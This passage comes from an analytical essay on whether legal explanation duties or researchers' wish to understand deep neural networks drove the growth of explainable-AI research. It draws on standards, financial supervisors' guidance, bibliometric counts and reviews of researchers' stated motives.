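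This argument is persuasive for detecting discrimination. But the claim that explanations become useless goes too far if it includes those the examiner produces, since attributions can suggest where to look, as heat maps did for the horse classifier. Bordt and colleagues partly allow for this. They note that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but they care that the examiner, not the lender, designs the tests. They don't specify which legal questions an examiner could settle with the lower level of access.

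An audit doesn't replace an individual explanation. It can show that a model treats groups fairly without telling an applicant that the lender used someone else's debt record. Auditors also need time, expertise and a legal right of access, which the applicant can't supply.

### What technical standards specify

Technical standards could turn general legal duties into requirements that engineers can check. In September 2025, the international standards organisation ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, IEC, published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a specification on explainability (ISO, 2025). Nannini and colleagues had listed its expected release as February 2024. The specification describes methods that can help different groups meet their goals for explanation.

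ISO's draft of March 2025 begins with the goals of developers, users, auditors, regulators and people affected by AI, then covers explanation at each stage of a system's life, from conception to retirement. It classifies explanations by the audience's expertise, the explanation's scope, depth and form, and the technical approach. Besides post-hoc methods and transparent models, the draft includes ordinary error analysis. An annex covers limitations such as confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessively persuasive explanations.

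The specification gives companies and regulators a shared vocabulary, which addresses Nannini and colleagues' complaint about definitions. However, it describes methods without setting a minimum standard for explanations. A bank could use it to select SHAP and document the choice, but would still have to show that the resulting explanation satisfies the applicable law.

European standards for the AI Act would carry more legal weight. In December 2022, the Commission drafted a request for such standards to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Their joint AI committee had explainability among its themes. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard for this purpose, a company that follows it can be presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. The two bodies can write their own standards or adopt international ones, but publication by ISO alone does not create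 this presumption.

In 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, partly because this work was late. Without a finished standard, developers still have to interpret "sufficiently transparent" largely for themselves. Such a standard would mainly help providers meet their duties to deployers under Article 13, but following it would not prove that an applicant had received the explanation that the GDPR requires.

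### What financial supervisors accept

Financial supervisors have gone further than most lawmakers in discussing particular methods. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reviewed guidance on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. It found that only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability explicitly. The others imply it, for instance by requiring firms to document a model's logic or expecting senior managers to understand and challenge it.

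They also found that official definitions of explainability differ. US agencies define it by how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's principles focus on whether affected people can understand an outcome. A UK bank regulator focuses on whether people can understand a model in non-technical terms. An explanation of the refused loan could meet the first definition but not the other two.

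The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gives the most specific guidance in the paper. It suggests that insurers could use a complex AI system only alongside tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limitations. Where the risks are high or the tools inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model. If they keep a complex model that they can't explain well enough, they should add safeguards such as human oversight and tighter control of data. They could also keep a traditional model and use a complex one only to challenge or fine-tune it.

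Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that explanation methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* notes that their paper also lists the lack of a ground truth as a limitation, which is central to Bordt and colleagues' argument. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues nevertheless suggest that supervisors may need to accept less explainability in exchange for better performance, provided that banks assess and manage the risks. They present this as their own view, not as BIS policy, and it is close to the opposite of Rudin's position.

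For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, the paper proposes limiting complex AI to certain kinds of risk or setting output floors, which restrict how far a model can lower the requirement. A floor limits the damage from a model's mistakes even if nobody can explain the model. It protects the bank's solvency but doesn't help a borrower whom the same model wrongly refuses.

Supervisors are also trying to improve the tools. A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025) describes a project with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to prototype explanation tools for financial supervision. A supervisor with its own tools and access to a bank's model would resemble Bordt and colleagues' independent examiner, and would depend less on explanations the bank chose.

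## Which driver the evidence supports

The evidence supports the demand for understanding models more strongly than regulation as a driver of research on explainable AI. It also suggests that neither would have had much effect without the spread of deep neural networks. Each counts as a driver if, with the same models available, researchers would have written noticeably fewer papers without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the evidence is indirect: when the papers appeared, what researchers said they wanted, where they worked and which subfields grew.

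### Too many candidates in 2016

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, the EU adopted the GDPR and DARPA issued its call for proposals. The number of papers began rising in 2017. Yearly counts can't separate the effects of these three possible drivers, especially when nobody knows how long each would take to affect publications. A researcher could apply LIME to a new dataset within weeks, whereas DARPA's teams only started work in May 2017.

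Some reviewers have drawn causal conclusions from the dates anyway. According to *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), the term "XAI" became popular only after DARPA's programme. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) credits government efforts in the EU, the US and China, and cites the GDPR. But *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021), a review about monitoring the condition of machinery, dates the surge of interest in the search term "Explainable AI" from 2016, before DARPA's teams had begun. DARPA's most plausible influence is on the name itself, and wider use of the name accounts for part of the rise in the counts.

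Jacovi found that explainable AI expanded fastest outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021. This timing only partly supports regulation as the driver. The GDPR took effect in 2018 and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but the GDPR was adopted in April 2016, too late to explain much of that year's jump, and the 2021 jump could equally reflect medical research during the pandemic.

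Deep learning had spread before any of these events. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) grouped papers by citation links and found two clusters on interpretability, with about 5,000 papers in total. The most cited of these papers dates from 2014 and has more than twice as many citations as the next. It introduced a way to see what happens inside the neural networks that were then taking over image recognition.

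Toner and Acharya also studied papers on robustness, which deals with models that usually work well but fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The number of these papers began to rise around 2015 and grew rapidly from around 2017, much as it did for papers on explanation. A right to explanation or a programme on explainable models is unlikely to have caused the growth in robustness research, so the similar timing suggests a shared cause, and deep learning is the obvious candidate. The comparison isn't conclusive, because two striking papers from 2014 and 2015 on fooling image classifiers may have prompted the robustness work by themselves.

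The AI Act offers a later test of whether regulation drives explainability research, with fewer other events that could explain a change. While EU institutions negotiated the Act, from 2021 to 2024, the number of explainability papers at the main AI conferences grew, but their share of all papers was about the same in 2025 as in 2020. This is evidence against regulation having a strong influence on AI specialists. It is weaker evidence about journals in law, medicine and engineering, where researchers may be more likely to write about compliance.

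### The goals that researchers state

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list references for each of their nine goals of explainable AI. A recount finds 134 different works, many of them under more than one goal:

| Goal | Works listed | Share of the 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 111 | 83% |
| Transferability | 50 | 37% |
| Accessibility | 31 | 23% |
| Confidence | 15 | 11% |
| Fairness | 14 | 10% |
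| Trustworthiness | 9 | 7% |
| Interactivity | 8 | 6% |
| Causality | 7 | 5% |
| Privacy awareness | 1 | 1% |

The two most common goals reflect the demand for understanding. Fairness and privacy awareness, the goals most closely related to regulation, account for only 15 works between them, and ten of those are also listed under informativeness.

Informativeness is also a very broad category, since almost any explanation method gives people information about a model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that nearly all rule-extraction techniques are based on this goal. Researchers were already extracting rules from neural networks in the 1990s, so this goal alone can't explain why the number of papers surged in 2017.

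Stated goals are also weak evidence of causes because researchers write introductions partly to persuade editors and readers that the work matters. A paper may cite the GDPR for this purpose even if the researchers would have done the same work without it. *Position* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) quotes Lipton's complaint that interpretability papers typically invoke trust, insight, fairness or causality, but that these motives are hard to connect with what the researchers then do. He says half of the papers produce a set of feature importance scores.

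Later reviews have looked at motives more directly. Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020), in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, searched seven databases for work from 2016 to 2020, found 221 articles and ended up with 64. One of them read every article and noted how it addressed the need for explanation, and all three then grouped these notes into themes. They arrived at six motivations:

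- generating trust, transparency and understanding
- complying with regulations, including the GDPR
- social responsibility, fairness and avoiding risk
- making models accountable and able to justify their results
- reducing bias and misinterpretation
- validating models and the explanations themselves.

Compliance, which was missing from the earlier nine goals, has its own category here. Gerlings and colleagues write that the GDPR caused a great stir in research and industry and directed both towards explainable AI. However, they excluded technical papers that did not discuss the need for explanation. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed many of the papers whose growth in number needs explaining and favoured those most likely to mention law.

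Whether a review lists regulation as a motive depends heavily on the categories it uses. The review on machinery includes obeying regulations among six needs. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* uses Adadi and Berrada's four reasons, which do not include regulation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* organises earlier findings around trust, transparency, understandability, usability and fairness, without a category for compliance.

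Trust is the most common motive in these later reviews, and it doesn't fit clearly under either driver. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a three-part definition of the key motivation: making AI more trustworthy, increasing users' trust in trustworthy AI, and increasing their distrust of untrustworthy AI. Gerlings and colleagues also mention a commercial reason, that greater trust should lead industry to use more machine learning. A company that wants customers to accept its product may pay for research on explanation even if it has little interest in how the model works and no legal duty to explain it.

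Citations suggest that legal scholarship had little direct influence on technical work, and they are harder to use for show than introductions. In Jacovi's collection of 5,199 papers, 44.4% of the citations from computer science papers to law papers go to a single article, "Accountable Algorithms". The percentages for the other law papers are consistent with a total of just 54 such citations. This count understates the influence of law because the database classifies Goodman and Flaxman's paper on the right to explanation as mathematics, and it might also leave out citations of the regulation itself.

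### Europe, the United States and China

If explanation duties lead to more explainability research, places that have them should produce more of it relative to their other work on AI. Toner and Acharya's data allow a rough comparison of interpretability and robustness research within the same regions, which helps account for a region's size because size affects both. The US led in both subjects. The EU was a close second in interpretability, with China far behind, but Chinese robustness papers had grown rapidly from 2018 to 2020. Toner and Acharya suggest the GDPR as one possible reason for the European result.

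Their caution is justified. The US led without any general right like the one in the GDPR, but American companies with European customers can fall under the GDPR, so the law may have encouraged research outside Europe. The comparison also groups the UK with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, although the GDPR applied in the UK as well.

Europe may simply be strong in this kind of research. ETO, a research observatory run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked at 18 clusters of papers on trustworthy AI. At least one European country was among the top three producers in 13 of them. China's low output may also have a broader cause than the absence of a law. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, Chinese researchers are less prominent in AI safety than in AI research overall.

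Other country rankings differ. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026) rank the US, the UK and Germany highest, based on 1,521 records from OpenAlex, an open database of research. They also report an earlier study of 13,961 Web of Science records in which the US and China dominated. The works in the smaller sample average 123 citations each, so it probably favours well-known papers. The UK and Germany both applied the GDPR, but their high ranking in that sample could reflect the early prominence of their research groups as easily as the effect of the law.

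Funding offers some evidence that governments supported this research for reasons other than compliance. *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, translated by CSET, covers the explainable AI programme of China's National Natural Science Foundation. It lists the programme's aims as meeting national strategic needs, developing basic research and talent, and supporting a dominant Chinese position in international competition. In the US, FAS's *Trust Issues* reviewed a random sample of National Science Foundation grants from 2018 to 2022. It estimates that 10–15% of the foundation's annual AI funding went to trustworthy AI, a category that includes interpretability, privacy, fairness and robustness. Robustness received the most.

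Funding acknowledgements in papers could support a finer comparison between countries, though they rarely include the reason the money was available. Biecek and Samek thank the Polish National Science Centre and the German Research Foundation, both in EU countries, but readers can't tell from this whether the GDPR made the grants more likely.

### Subfields with and without explanation duties

Mechanistic interpretability is the clearest case of growth without a legal demand, since no law requires anyone to identify a network's circuits. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 3 papers using the term in Web of Science for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. This was more than a sevenfold increase, while papers on "explainable artificial intelligence" roughly doubled. The counts are tiny and leave out blogs and forums, where the field began informally. People who post on a forum are unlikely to be doing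 it for a regulator. Since 2025, however, governments have also promoted interpretability, so curiosity and safety concerns may not explain all of its more recent growth.

This shows that the wish to understand models can sustain a research field on its own, but not that it led to the thousands of papers on other kinds of explanation.

Credit and medicine are more useful for judging those papers. If legal duties were the main cause of the growth, research on credit should stand out, because lenders have some of the oldest and most specific duties to give reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in finance* (2026), which covers credit scoring, risk assessment and market prediction, draws on only 90 peer-reviewed articles. *The explainable AI (XAI) in healthcare* reports exponential growth up to 2024, and Jacovi also found exponential growth in medicine.

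Medicine would probably have more papers than finance anyway, because medical researchers are expected to publish, while a bank that develops a better way to check its models may prefer to keep it secret. The 90 articles are also only those the reviewers selected, so they don't measure the whole field.

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, but this duty produced no boom in explanation research over the next four decades. Lenders could comply by using models that were already easy to explain, as FICO did with logistic regression. A legal duty to give reasons creates demand for new explanation methods mainly when companies want to use black-box models.

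The demand for understanding has the same limitation. Physicians wanted explanations from expert systems, yet research on such explanations largely lapsed when those systems lost popularity. Both demands therefore existed long before 2017. By then, however, opaque models had improved enough that people wanted to use them.

### Explanations for developers and for the people affected

The two drivers would be easier to tell apart if they produced different kinds of research. Biecek and Samek argue that explainable AI already contains two cultures, which they name after the attacking and defending teams in computer security:

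| | RED | BLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on data, exploring and debugging models | Responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics |
| Readers | Developers, AI researchers and other expert users | Customers, patients and other lay users |
| Main time of use | While training the model | While using the model |
| Desired quality | Faithful to the model and data, and useful for taking action | Simple and easy to understand |

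They illustrate the division with a model that predicts the risk of dying from COVID-19, which a health service might use to decide who gets a vaccine first. RED explanations would help researchers learn about a new disease and find the model's errors, while BLUE explanations would help patients and doctors decide whether to trust the model.

Some methods fit the division well, such as counterfactuals for a borrower refused a loan and SpRAy for a developer looking for faults. But Biecek and Samek put SHAP, a feature-importance method, in an added "Purple" category for methods that serve both audiences. Since feature importance is the most common type of explanation, a paper's choice of method is often weak evidence of which driver motivated it.

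BLUE is also broader than regulation. A patient may want to know the reasons for a diagnosis whether or not the law requires the hospital to give them, and companies may offer explanations to win customers' trust.

Biecek and Samek believe that RED research is underexplored. Most of the highly cited reviews from 2023 that they examined concentrated on trust, users' rights and people without technical training. This seems to conflict with the tally from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in which informativeness leads by a wide margin. The two findings may describe different literatures, because reviewers can write at length about ethics while the methods they review mostly extract information from models.

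There may also be more RED research than published papers show. Biecek and Samek point out that companies may keep methods that improve their models as trade secrets, whereas explanations for customers have to be visible. They also complain that reviewers often expect tests with ordinary users, which makes methods meant only for developers harder to publish. If they are right, counting papers underestimates the demand for understanding models.

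### When compliance requires understanding

Supervisors expect a bank's model validator to challenge the model's developers, and nobody can do that without understanding the model, so the validator is hard to place in either culture. On this view, the two drivers are one activity that two people describe differently.

*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) supports this view. It adopts the RED and BLUE division but includes compliance officers and institutional auditors, as well as developers, among RED's users. It also links RED explanations to documenting risks under Article 9 of the AI Act. Research that looks like pure debugging may therefore exist partly because of the Act.

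The objection is convincing about what validators do, but two causes can be distinct even when they lead to the same work. A bank would lose money on a bad model even without a supervisor, so it would probably still check its models. Separating the two causes requires knowing how much less the bank would check, and how much less research it would need, if the supervisor's expectations disappeared.

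The growth in explainable AI research may not divide neatly between the two drivers. As an invented example, suppose the field would produce 100 papers a year with neither driver, 400 with only the demand for understanding, 150 with only regulation, and 700 with both. Removing regulation would reduce the total by 300 papers, and removing the demand for understanding would reduce it by 550. These reductions add up to 850, although the two drivers added only 600 papers, because 250 papers need both drivers and are counted twice. They are like the 20 points in the credit formula that apply only when an applicant has both high debt and a late payment. Any percentage of the growth attributed to regulation therefore depends on a convention for dividing those papers between the drivers.

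A change in the law that doesn't affect the use of black-box models would be better evidence than another count of the goals stated in papers. The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for credit scoring and other high-risk uses until December 2027, while companies continue to adopt black-box models. If European research on explanations for those uses slows relative to research elsewhere, regulation was probably supporting some of it. Steady output would be harder to interpret, because researchers may be preparing for the new date.
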